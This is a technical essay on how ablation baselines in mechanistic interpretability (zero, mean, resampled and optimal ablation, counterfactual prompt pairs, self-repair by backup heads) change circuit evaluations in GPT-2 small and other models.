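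That error should cancel out of an average score if the network responds linearly to the replacement. In the second-order approximation from the previous section, resampling changes the average score by hσ²/2 compared with mean ablation, where h is the curvature of the score. Averaging the replacement activations over n prompts shrinks this change to hσ²/(2n). If h is negative, the score rises with n, as it did for the IOI circuit. The approximation is crude when a test replaces almost the whole network, but a steady rise still suggests that the network responds nonlinearly.

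### Minimal pairs

Matched counterfactuals allow much finer control than averages because the experimenter can change one detail and hold the rest constant. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible completion is any two-digit number above 32. For each prompt, they made a counterfactual by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01.

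The two sentences have the same noun, century and grammar, and both need a two-digit ending, so the circuit only has to explain how the model uses the "32". It doesn't have to explain why the model produces a number, or how the model represents the fact that wars don't usually last two hundred years.

Their score was the probability the model gives to years after the start year, minus the probability it gives to the start year and earlier ones. The full model scored 81.7%. When the circuit's connections carried information from the real prompt and the rest of the model ran on the 01 version, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score.

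Hanna and colleagues chose the 01 prompts because they cause errors, so the prompts are less neutral than they sound in Conmy and colleagues' description, which says they have no bias against particular endings. A component that normally makes years above 32 more likely will, on the 01 prompt, make years above 01 more likely, including the wrong answers 02 to 32.

Their reverse experiment supports this description. When they ran the circuit on 01 prompts and the rest of the model on the real prompts, the score fell to −36.6%. Assigning equal probability to every year from 00 to 99, regardless of the start year, would score about −2% on average over their range of start years, so the replacement did more than remove information. The strength of its effect also varies between prompts, because there are only four wrong years above 01 when the start year is 05, but 89 when it is 90.

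For the same task, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses a different reference, the mean over 100 prompts with impossible completions, in which the war would have to end before the century in which it began. If the start years in those prompts vary, their average doesn't favour years just after 01. But unlike the clean prompts, these have no correct ending. If some component checks whether the two centuries are compatible, its output would change too, and the circuit might have to include it.

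*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares the 01 replacement with Gaussian noise. Noise provides no second sentence to compare with the clean one, so it is much harder to list what the circuit doesn't have to explain.

A minimal pair can also limit where in the prompt an ablation has a direct effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the clean prompt contains a repeated stretch of text, and the counterfactual replaces the repeated part with random tokens. The prompts differ at only five positions, so resampling directly changes activations only there. Activations at later positions can differ only if attention heads carry the difference forward. The random tokens are about as common as the ones they replace, so the circuit doesn't have to explain effects of token frequency.

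### One set of heads, two signals

An experimenter can also use several counterfactuals in turn to find out what a component carries. Wang and colleagues did this to separate the two signals in the S-inhibition heads: the repeated name ("avoid John") and the place where it first appeared ("avoid the second name in the sentence"). Both signals lead to the same answer in an ordinary IOI prompt, so the researchers built sentences in which the signals disagree.

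The clean prompt stays the same, and only the output of the S-inhibition heads comes from another sentence. The table's second column shows which name the heads should suppress, and the third shows where that name first appeared. The names are illustrative, and the logit differences are averages over many prompts.

| Names in the other sentence | Repeated name | First appears as | Logit difference |
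|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (unchanged) | John | second name | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | unrelated | second name | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | second name | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | first name | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | unrelated | first name | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | first name | −3.16 |

The shared-information rule accounts for the result in each row. "Alice and Bob … Bob" shares the position signal with the clean prompt but not the name signal, so the position signal survives the replacement and the drop from 3.55 to 2.45 comes from losing the name signal. "John and Mary … John" shares the name but reverses the position, and the model now ranks the wrong answer above the correct one.

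The estimates given earlier, 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name, summarise these six results. If each signal counts as +1 when correct, −1 when reversed and 0 when unrelated, the sum weighted by these estimates is within 0.3 of the measured logit difference on average. The position signal is evidently about the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, because taking the heads' output from sentences with longer openings but the same distance left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56).

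So how much these heads matter depends on the counterfactual. Replacing their output lowers the logit difference by 1.1 if the counterfactual changes only the names, by about 4.5 if it swaps the positions, and by 6.7 if it reverses both signals.

The choice of reference inputs can determine whether the heads that feed into the S-inhibition heads appear to matter. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with output from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they replaced the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names and kept the positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. A researcher who tested only with new names in the same positions could easily conclude that these heads are not part of the circuit.

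### When the reference input has its own answer

A counterfactual that changes the correct answer removes evidence for the original answer and makes the components outside the circuit supply evidence for a different one. The circuit has to outweigh that opposing evidence.

Suppose the circuit adds 1 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one. An excluded part of the network adds 2 on the clean input, −2 on its matched counterfactual and 0 on average. The full model's lead on the clean input is then 3.

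- Mean ablation replaces the +2 with 0. The lead is +1, and the model still gives the right answer.
- Paired resampling replaces the +2 with −2. The lead is −1, and the model gives the wrong answer.
- Marginal resampling, if half of the reference inputs give +2 and half −2, produces a lead of 3 on half of the runs and −1 on the rest. The average lead is +1, as with the mean, but the model is right only half of the time.

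The circuit's contribution is the same in all three tests. More generally, suppose contributions add up and the counterfactual reverses the sign of the excluded part. If the circuit supplies a fraction c of the full lead, mean ablation recovers c and paired resampling recovers 2c − 1. In the example, c is 1/3, which gives scores of 33% and −33%. A circuit must supply more than half of the lead to get the right answer under paired resampling, while any positive contribution is enough under mean ablation.

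Miller and colleagues found a very similar case in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model. Neel Nanda and colleagues had looked for the part of the model that recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Each matched pair of prompts uses two athletes who play different sports. For example, the clean prompt might be about Phil Simms, a football player, and the counterfactual about Babe Ruth, who played baseball.

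Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of roughly 33%, as expected from chance, because the model no longer has any information about the athlete and there are three sports to choose from. Resampling the whole model from the matched prompts gave an accuracy of 0%. This is also expected, since a model that receives only information about Babe Ruth should answer "baseball", which is never right for a football player.

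The proposed circuit also scored 0% under resampling, but far more under mean ablation. The circuit may well push towards the right sport, but too weakly to outweigh everything else in the model pushing towards the wrong one, so the 0% doesn't show that it contributes nothing. Miller and colleagues add that the result doesn't refute the original claim, because Nanda and colleagues were trying to locate factual recall, not find a complete circuit.

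ABC prompts mostly avoid this problem in IOI. If an excluded head's output comes from a sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi, it might make "Gary" more likely, but logit difference compares only "Mary" and "John". If the counterfactual swapped Mary and John instead, the head's output would push the model towards the wrong answer.

Changing the scale of the score can remove some of the disagreement. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, score a circuit as

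(L(circuit) − L(all ablated)) / (L(full model) − L(all ablated))

where L is the average log probability of the right answer. The score is 0 when the whole model runs on counterfactual activations and 1 when nothing is ablated. Apply the same scaling to the leads in the example, and assume that the circuit's own +1 also becomes −1 on the counterfactual. The fully ablated lead is then −3 under paired resampling, and the circuit scores (−1 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 1/3. Under mean ablation the fully ablated lead is 0, and the circuit scores 1/3 again. In a network where contributions simply add up, the two baselines therefore agree once the score takes account of the counterfactual's push. Accuracy doesn't allow this correction, because a lead of −1 and a lead of −3 both count as wrong.

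### Four counterfactuals for one protein task

Pomerants and colleagues also tested how much a circuit depends on the choice of counterfactual. They studied ESM-3, a transformer trained on protein sequences, which are strings of amino acids. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small differences. If an experimenter hides one amino acid in one copy, the model can often fill it in from the other.

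Their counterfactuals all corrupt the other copy and leave the copy with the hidden amino acid alone. They compared the circuits that resulted from four ways of doing this:

- replacing every amino acid with the one that most readily substitutes for it in evolution, which largely preserves the segment's chemistry
- replacing half of the amino acids with very unlikely substitutes
- shuffling the segment, which preserves its composition but not its order
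- masking the whole segment, which preserves only its length and position

All of these badly damaged the model's predictions, much more than corrupting a control segment elsewhere in the protein in the same way. Corrupting only 20% of the segment did less damage. For each counterfactual, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that scored at least 85% on the scale above.

The similar substitutions gave the smallest circuits for natural, imperfect repeats. For exact repeats, the unlikely substitutions gave circuits of comparable size. The circuits from similar substitutions were largely contained in the larger ones, so all four methods found a common core.

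There are two possible explanations for why the similar substitutions gave smaller circuits. By the shared-information rule, a counterfactual with nearly the same chemistry leaves less for the circuit to explain, so components that track only chemistry can be left out. Pomerants and colleagues suggest instead that this counterfactual gives a more accurate ranking of how much each component matters for detecting repeats, so the circuit includes fewer irrelevant ones.

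Cross-evaluation favours the ranking explanation, at least for the components that matter most. Circuits found with one counterfactual had comparable scores when the researchers evaluated them with the others. If the small circuits had been small only because they had less to explain, they should have done badly when tested with a counterfactual that removes more.

The agreement was less complete for individual neurons. Of the neurons found with similar substitutions, 83.29% also appeared in the circuits found by shuffling. The figure was 73.5% among neurons that respond to groups of similar amino acids or to other biological properties, so these neurons seem to depend somewhat more on the choice of reference input.

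The choice of reference input mattered much less here than in the experiments on the S-inhibition heads. All four corruptions break the match between the two copies and leave the rest of the protein unchanged, so they remove largely the same information. The researchers also kept only proteins where the counterfactual changed the model's prediction, which excludes cases where a corruption left enough of the repeat for the model to use.

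## When does a test fail because of the replacement value itself?

A circuit can contain everything that produces a behaviour and still fail its ablation test, because the replacement values can push later layers towards a different output. In the athlete example, activations from a prompt about Babe Ruth make the model more likely to answer "baseball", and the effect of a circuit that favours "football" may be too weak to outweigh them. The circuit's score then depends on the replacement values as well as on which components the circuit omits.

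Li and Janson divide the harm from a replacement into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, and it has two forms. The replacement may make the network process the clean input x as if it were another input x′. Or it may conflict with what the intact components carry, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training, so their outputs may make little sense.

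Each kind of harm can occur in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentence.

- Deletion: suppose the S-inhibition heads output something that carries no signal about either name. Nothing now steers the name movers away from "John", and the logit difference should fall towards zero.
- Imitating another input: suppose their output comes from a sentence in which "Mary" is the repeated name. The name movers now avoid "Mary". In the experiment described earlier, this took the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, far past the zero that deletion alone would lead one to expect.
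- An impossible combination: suppose a head's output comes from a sentence built on a different template. The positions no longer correspond, so the residual stream may hold the encoding of a name together with a head output computed for a comma. No sentence would produce that.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference between deletion and imitation with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Suppose the full model gives the right label a probability of 99%. If the component's information is removed, a sensible model would give each label 50%, and the KL divergence from the full model would be 0.64. If the component's activation is instead replaced with the one from the other input, the model gives the wrong label 99%, and the divergence is 4.5. Marginal resampling draws each activation half of the time, so the average divergence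 is about 2.25. This is more than three times the divergence from deletion, even though the component normally produces both activations.

Impossible combinations seem to matter a good deal in practice. For circuits that Li and Janson found by automated search, the loss on IOI was 1.779 with marginal resampling and 0.264 with mean ablation. On the greater-than task, where the model completes a year, the losses were only 0.056 and 0.033. Both baselines remove all information about the current prompt from the ablated components, so this removal doesn't explain the difference between them. Li and Janson attribute it to the templates. Their greater-than prompts share one template and differ only in the noun and the years, whereas two IOI prompts can differ at almost every position.

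### Redwood Research's objections to zeros and means

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already criticised zero and mean ablation in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* (2022). Causal scrubbing is a method for testing an explanation by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable.

The first objection to zero and mean ablation is that both take the network off distribution in an unprincipled way. Neither zero nor the mean has to be close to any activation the module actually produces. For example, if a module outputs two numbers and its activations form a ring when plotted, the mean lies in the empty middle. Training has not constrained how later layers respond to such values, so the ablated model may perform worse or better than it should. Redwood Research considers zero slightly more reasonable for a model trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations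 to zero during training, but notes that it is rarely clear how such a model handles the zeros.

The second objection is that these baselines can shift measured performance in either direction. Suppose that setting a certain module to its mean raises a regression model's answer by 1, while resampling the module changes nothing because none of its ordinary values affects the answer. On one set of inputs, the right answer is 10 and the model outputs 12. Mean ablation raises the output to 13 and the squared error from 4 to 9, so the module looks useful. On another set, the right answer is again 10 but the model outputs 8. Mean ablation raises the output to 9 and lowers the squared error from 4 to 1, so the module looks harmful.

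The sign changes in this example only because the experimenter scores the model against the right answers. If the experimenter scored it against the full model's own output, mean ablation would add an error of 1 in both cases. The module would still look important when it isn't, but the two results would agree. Redwood Research's third objection, that these baselines remove variation the model may depend on, concerns tests that a circuit passes too easily.

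*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) restates all three objections to mean ablation but uses it anyway. The researchers had found causal scrubbing's resampling condition much harder to satisfy, and they judged the drawbacks of using means to be "not so bad". They also call mean ablation strictly weaker than that condition. This isn't true of every network, since the component with output (a − 5)² passes under resampling and fails under mean ablation. It is also unclear why resampling is harder to satisfy. The test may be more thorough, or its replacement values may themselves do damage.

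Li and Janson doubt that staying on distribution is a useful requirement inside a network. They point out that one can usually recover a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. If so, nearly any replacement creates a combination the network would never produce, even when the new value is ordinary in itself. They look instead at how later layers respond. A value the component never produces does no harm if later layers respond to it as they would to the original, while an ordinary value can still make them respond as if the input were different.

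*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases its evaluations on counterfactual activations, citing the argument that each component then takes only values it would actually take in practice. This rules out values in the empty middle of the ring, but the replaced components can still conflict with the rest, although closely matched prompts should make such conflicts less common.

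A component may never take its mean value, so an alternative is to replace its activation with the value it takes most often. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama call this peak ablation in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024). They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the bin that contains the most activations. Their working model is that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving it away from this default adds noise as well as removing information.

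One study tested peak ablation, which replaces each neuron's activation with its most common value, by overwriting randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers of four models. With half of the neurons overwritten in OPT 1.3B, a language model, next-token accuracy fell from 55.1% to 44.5% with peak values, 42.4% with means and 41.8% with zeros. It fell to between 26% and 30% with activations from random or machine-generated text, a harsher kind of resampling than drawing from task prompts. No method was best in every case. With 90% of the neurons overwritten in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, accuracy was 11.2% with zeros and only 6.4% with peak values. One possible reason is that the neurons' most common values may not occur together.

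### Fitting the constant

Peak ablation relies on a guess about which constant will harm performance least. In optimal ablation, Li and Janson search for that constant directly. They ask how well the model could have performed a task without a given component, and they make four parts of this question precise.

- Performance means the average loss on the task's inputs, measured against the full model's own predictions.
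- The experimenter may change only the component's value and must leave the rest of the model as it is.
- "Without the component" means that the replacement is independent of the input, which makes this a total ablation.
- Among all such replacements, the relevant one is the least harmful.

If two replacements both remove all of a component's information about the input, but one does more damage, the extra damage can't be due to the missing information.

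In the notation used earlier, the loss gap of an ablation is

Δ = E[L(M(x | do(a = ã)), M(x))]

where L is the loss, here KL divergence, and the average is over task inputs x from D. The full model's loss against itself is zero, so there is nothing to subtract. The optimal constant is

a* = argmin over c of E[L(M(x | do(a = c)), M(x))]

With squared error as the loss, optimal ablation gives errors of 1, 0 and 0 for the three components in the earlier table. The first two match mean ablation. The third, for the output (a − 5)², is lower than under mean ablation because the constant can be 4 or 6.

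Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller loss gap than optimal ablation. Let g(c) be the expected loss when the replacement value is the constant c.

1. A total ablation writes in some value A, possibly random, that is independent of x.
2. If A happens to equal c, the inputs still follow the distribution D, because A provides no information about them. The expected loss in that case is g(c).
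3. Averaged over the possible values of A, the expected loss is E[g(A)].
4. By definition, g(a*) is no larger than g(c) for any c, so it is no larger than the average E[g(A)].

The proof covers zero ablation, mean ablation and marginal resampling. It doesn't cover paired resampling, because the counterfactual depends on x, so step 2 fails. Li and Janson call optimal ablation the unique answer to their question. The loss gap is unique, but the constant isn't always. In the last example, the constants 4 and 6 do equally well.

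There is no formula for a* in a real network. Li and Janson start at the component's mean and use stochastic gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. For each small batch of prompts, they run the full and ablated models, calculate how the divergence between them changes with the constant, and adjust the constant slightly to reduce it. This can only approximate the minimum, so the measured gap tends to be an overestimate. In the (a − 5)² example, the slope at the mean is exactly zero, so descent would never leave it, although the mean is the worst constant between 4 and 6. A mean estimated from a finite sample would be slightly off 5, and descent would then reach 4 or 6.

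### Results on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson included optimal ablation in their comparison of baselines on single heads and MLP blocks, again with IOI prompts. They fitted a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt and a single constant for all later positions. Optimal ablation had an average loss gap of 0.0035. The next lowest was 0.030, for paired resampling.

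| Baseline | Optimal gap as a share of this baseline's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with paired resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Marginal resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Paired resample | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about two thirds of the damage under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation were avoidable. The rank correlations measure how closely each baseline's ordering of the components matches the ordering from paired resampling. Li and Janson use paired resampling for comparison because matched prompts share most of their tokens, which makes impossible combinations less likely. They consider it probably the best earlier measure of deletion where a good counterfactual exists.

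The two methods agree less on the size of the components' gaps than on their order. For the median component, the optimal gap was 88.9% of the paired gap, but the average optimal gap was only 12% of the average paired gap. A minority of components must therefore have much larger gaps under paired resampling. These components may carry the identity of the names, since the counterfactuals contain different names and could make the model more likely to predict them.

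Li and Janson then searched for whole circuits in GPT-2 small. They divided the model into 32,491 connections and ran a separate search for each baseline, so each circuit they compared was chosen to do well under its own baseline. With 1,000 connections left in place, loss was 32% lower under optimal ablation than under paired resampling, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under marginal resampling.

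The comparison with paired resampling is the most informative. A counterfactual activation can carry information about the clean prompt and a constant can't, so optimal ablation removes at least as much of that information. If it still does less damage, some of the damage under paired resampling is probably spoofing. Optimal ablation was also at a disadvantage here, because for circuits Li and Janson fitted only one constant per component and used it at every position after the initial padding token, while the other baselines could use different values at different positions. They did this so the method would also work on ordinary text, where the positions in two passages rarely correspond.

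The circuits that researchers found by hand looked much better under optimal ablation than under the other baselines. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's on IOI and 42% lower on the greater-than task. Under the other baselines, automated search found circuits smaller than the hand-found ones, with losses 84% to 85% lower on IOI and 70% to 84% lower on greater-than.

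Li and Janson argue that spoofing makes the hand-found circuits look worse than they are. They think these circuits probably contain the important components, since researchers built them from a detailed understanding of the mechanism. This is plausible but somewhat circular, because part of the evidence for the IOI circuit came from an ablation test with counterfactual means, and a better baseline should help settle whether that circuit is nearly complete.

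### Is all of the excess spoofing?

Li and Janson conclude that when another total ablation has a larger loss gap than optimal ablation, spoofing causes the entire difference. They reason that the optimal constant does less damage without passing on more information about the input. The proof shows that this constant never does more damage than another total ablation, and a constant by definition carries no information about the particular input. But neither fact rules out that the optimal constant may also repair some damage.

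A constant can carry information about the task even though it carries none about the particular prompt. For the component that always outputs 5, zero ablation has an error of 25 and optimal ablation has an error of 0. By Li and Janson's definitions, the entire error of 25 is spoofing. But if the constant 5 signals that a name comes next, a researcher who wants to explain why the model produces a name at all would say that zero ablation deleted part of the mechanism. What counts as deletion therefore depends on the task distribution, as does the scope of a circuit under mean ablation.

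The fitted constant may also activate a mechanism that the model does not ordinarily use. Suppose that a component outputs +1 when "Mary" is right and −1 when "John" is right, and that the next layer passes this value on as the answer. Suppose also that if the value is 7, the layer works out the answer by another route, which otherwise has no effect. The optimal constant is then 7, and the loss gap is zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, and the answer is lost. The component supplies everything the model ordinarily uses to answer, so the damage under mean ablation comes from deleting that information, and the optimal constant hides this damage.

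Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant could activate a dormant mechanism, but they think a model is unlikely to have many that could perform a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. That seems reasonable in general, but GPT-2 small does have backup name movers, which take over the copying on IOI when an experimenter disables the regular ones. A useful experiment would test whether fitted constants activate these heads more strongly than means do.

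Overfitting is also a concern. A circuit test may require a constant for almost every component, which in GPT-2 small means roughly 19,000 adjustable numbers, and fitting that many might amount to retraining the model on the task. To check for this, Li and Janson compared the circuits from their search with random circuits of similar size.

| Loss | Mean | Marginal resample | Paired resample | Optimal |
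|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, random circuits | 4.529 | 6.527 | 4.264 | 2.723 |
| IOI, circuit from search | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Greater-than, random circuits | 1.010 | 2.109 | 1.785 | 0.900 |
| Greater-than, circuit from search | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

The constants were fitted for only 200 batches here, compared with 10,000 in the main experiments, so the optimal losses are higher than they need to be. That probably explains why paired resampling has the lower loss in the last row.

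Fitted constants can't turn an arbitrary set of connections into a working circuit. Even with them, the random circuits' loss is about 15 times that of the circuit found by the search on IOI, and about 31 times on greater-than. But on IOI the constants reduce the random circuits' loss by 40% compared with mean ablation, perhaps by making names in general more likely. Random circuits are also easier to rule out than a nearly complete circuit that lacks a head it needs, because a well-chosen constant might partly compensate for the missing head.

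The constants also depend on which other components the experimenter ablates. Suppose that a is 4 or 6, that b is always 10 − a, and that the output is a + b, which is always 10. If the experimenter ablates only a, the best constant is 5 and the squared error is 1, because b still varies. If the experimenter ablates both, any two constants that add up to 10 give zero error, so the constant for a is arbitrary and can fall far outside a's usual range, as with 100 and −90.

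The constants in optimal ablation must be fitted separately for each circuit. ACDC can't use optimal ablation because it tests connections one by one and would have to refit the constants at every step. Adding a head to a circuit also changes the replacement values for all the excluded heads, so the resulting improvement in the score is not due to the added head alone.

Even with perfectly fitted constants, optimal ablation may not test the claim a researcher has in mind. A pass shows that at least one set of constants lets the circuit perform the task. Many readers would take "the rest does not matter" to mean something stronger, for example that any ordinary activation would do. A failure is more informative, because if the circuit fails with the best constants, no other total ablation would do better on the same loss, and the excluded part must supply information about the input that the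 circuit needs. These conclusions hold only if the fit came close to the true minimum.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that searches for the most damaging ablations, whereas Li and Janson search for the least damaging replacement values. The method divides a model's weights into components and requires that, on any given input, one can ablate the unimportant ones in any combination without changing the output. Testing every combination would take far too long, so the researchers sample some at random and use gradient ascent to find others that change the output as much as possible. Their search adjusts how far to ablate each part of the weights, while Li and Janson's adjusts the value that replaces an activation. Still, a circuit that passed both kinds of test would support a much stronger claim than one that passed only with fitted constants.

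### Optimal ablation since 2024

Later researchers have mostly treated optimal ablation as one option among several. Mueller and colleagues include it as a comparison in a benchmark built around counterfactual activations. Li and Subramani cite it as an alternative to zero ablation but use mean ablation when they repeat their main experiments with another baseline.

In an independent test, Zhang and colleagues fitted constants to the 26-head IOI circuit, again with one constant per component for all positions, and stopped when the loss on separate validation prompts no longer improved. The circuit scored 0.906 under this optimal ablation, compared with 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling. Scoring lower than under mean ablation doesn't contradict the proof, because the constants were fitted to minimise KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, while the score is based on the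 logit difference between two names. The means also varied by template and position, which the fitted constants could not do.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the 0.9% of prompts on which GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A circuit that explains the model should make the same mistakes. With optimal constants, the circuit matched the model on nearly all of the prompts the model got right, but it reproduced only 10.0% of the errors, compared with 15.2% under mean ablation and 40.6% under resampling. Errors this rare have little effect on an average loss, so fitting the constants to that loss does little to preserve them.

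A circuit that answers at random would reproduce half of the errors, because there are only two names to choose from, so the 40.6% doesn't show that resampling reveals the source of the errors. Zhang and colleagues also compared the errors with correct answers on which the model's preference was equally weak. Under resampling, the circuit chose the wrong name on 40.0% of these errors, but also on 28.7% of the matched prompts that the model got right. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from the circuit's general tendency to get close cases wrong.

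Optimal ablation did better on a second task, in which a small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. For the hand-found circuit, its fitted constants reproduced 42.5% of the model's errors, compared with 35.8% for means and 38.9% for resampling. They also gave the best agreement on prompts the model got right.

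## When does a test pass although the excluded part matters?

The third objection in *Causal scrubbing* is that zero and mean ablation can make a component look irrelevant even when the model relies on it. Both hold the component's output at a fixed value, which removes its variation. If the model depends on that variation, a passing test may not show that the component is irrelevant.

Redwood Research gives the example of a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. The model normally computes its output from M1 and M2, but when dropout sets M2 to zero, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. As a concrete case, suppose M1 and M2 each output +1 or −1 equally often, the right answer is their product, and M3 always has the same value as M2. The model multiplies M1 by M2, or by M3 if M2 is 0.

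- Zero and mean ablation both set M2 to 0, since 0 is also its mean. M3 takes over, every answer is right, and M2 looks irrelevant.
- Marginal resampling gives M2 an ordinary value, so M3 stays unused. Half of the answers are wrong.

Redwood Research concedes that the example is "somewhat unrealistic". It depends on dropout, which has trained the model to cope with the same value the experimenter substitutes.

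The first result is correct if the claim is that the model can do the task without M2, but wrong if the claim is that the model doesn't use M2. Under zero ablation, the circuits M1+M2 and M1+M3 both pass, although only M1+M2 describes how the model normally works. Under marginal resampling, only M1+M2 passes. Optimal ablation wouldn't help, because the best constant for M2 is 0, which activates M3.

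### Self-repair in trained models

Something similar happens in trained language models. When researchers ablate one component, later components often change their output and partly preserve the behaviour, an effect called self-repair. In GPT-2 small, according to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating the three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%, because eight backup name movers make up for most of the loss. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. A circuit that kept the backups and left out the name movers might therefore score quite well even though it would be wrong about which heads normally do the copying.

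Ahmad and colleagues review several earlier explanations of self-repair, including Rushing and Nanda's, which attributes it partly to normalisation. A transformer rescales the residual stream before later layers read it, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the others. Rushing and Nanda also found late-layer neurons that normally oppose an earlier head but stop when an experimenter ablates it. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

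Resampling doesn't reliably prevent self-repair. According to Ahmad and colleagues, researchers have observed it under mean ablation and under resampling from either matched task prompts or general text. In the toy example, resampling exposes M2 because M3 responds only to an exact zero. But a backup that responds whenever the main signal is weak or wrong could also respond to a resampled activation.

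Backups are also hard to identify in advance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. For example, ablating M3 while M2 is running changes nothing. The paper proposes measuring each candidate's ablation effect with the primary components running and again without them, then ranking candidates by how much the effect grows.

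On GPT-2 small, this ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.603. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an average score of 0.40, so the method isn't just finding heads that react to any disturbance. Removing the name movers while freezing the highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs sharply reduced the logit difference, which suggests that changes in these heads' outputs preserve the answer.

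### Every replacement as a dose

On the usual account, ablation activates backup components. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of these components were already counteracting the ablated one, and that ablation merely stops them from doing so. A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, because it measures the response at only one replacement value.

They therefore put every possible replacement on one axis. Take a clean prompt x and a matched prompt x′ with the opposite answer. Let m be the midpoint of the component's two activations, and let Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Replacing the activation with v then amounts to a dose of

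λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose is +1 if v is the clean activation and −1 if v is the activation on the matched prompt. At 0, the component is at the midpoint and doesn't favour either answer.

If the component outputs 6 on the clean prompt and 4 on its partner, then m is 5, Δ is −2, and the formula reduces to λ = v − 5. If the prompts swap roles, it becomes λ = 5 − v.

| Baseline | Dose if the clean activation is 6 | Dose if the clean activation is 4 |
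|---|---|---|
| No ablation | +1 | +1 |
| Mean (v = 5) | 0 | 0 |
| Paired resample | −1 | −1 |
| Marginal resample | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| Zero (v = 0) | −5 | +5 |

Zero ablation sets the activation far outside its natural range, with opposite effects on the two kinds of prompt. It inserts the wrong signal at five times its normal strength on prompts where the clean activation is 6, and the right signal at five times its normal strength on the others, where the ablated model may therefore do better than the full one. The two effects on the signal still average to 0, so an average score may again fail to distinguish zero ablation from mean ablation, but accuracy on individual prompts might distinguish them.

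Mean ablation isn't always neutral either. Suppose another pair of prompts gives activations of 5.6 and 5.2. The midpoint is 5.4 and Δ is −0.4, so replacing the activation with the dataset mean of 5 gives a dose of −2. A small difference between the two activations makes the dose large, and in Ahmad and colleagues' data mean ablation reached doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. For two name movers in GPT-2 small, the median dose was almost exactly 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for one head and 8% for the other. The same mean ablation can therefore be a different intervention on different prompts.

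### Does ablation switch the backups on?

To answer this, Ahmad and colleagues measured the response at several doses. They asked four open language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 52.7% to 56.6% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

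They set the core to a chosen dose and then examined 81 later units, mostly single neurons, one at a time. In the altered model, they replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. This drop is the unit's contribution E. Between doses of −1 and +1, they propose that it follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

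Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core favours neither answer, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit that works against the core has a negative γ and is called a counterweight, while one that passes on the core's signal has a positive γ and is called a relay.

A unit can follow such a line and still look dormant in the intact model. If own is 2 and γ is −2, the unit contributes 0 at the clean dose of +1, 1 at a dose of +½, and 2 at a dose of 0. Someone who compared only the intact and mean-ablated models would think the unit had switched on. Testing intermediate doses can distinguish this unit from M3 in Redwood Research's example, which contributes nothing at +½ and takes over completely at 0. This may also reconcile the straight-line account with the finding that the IOI backups are hard to detect in the intact model.

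The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The median error was within 9% of the unit's range of response. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely the unit's input weights matched the core's output, which suggests that the connection exists before any ablation. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

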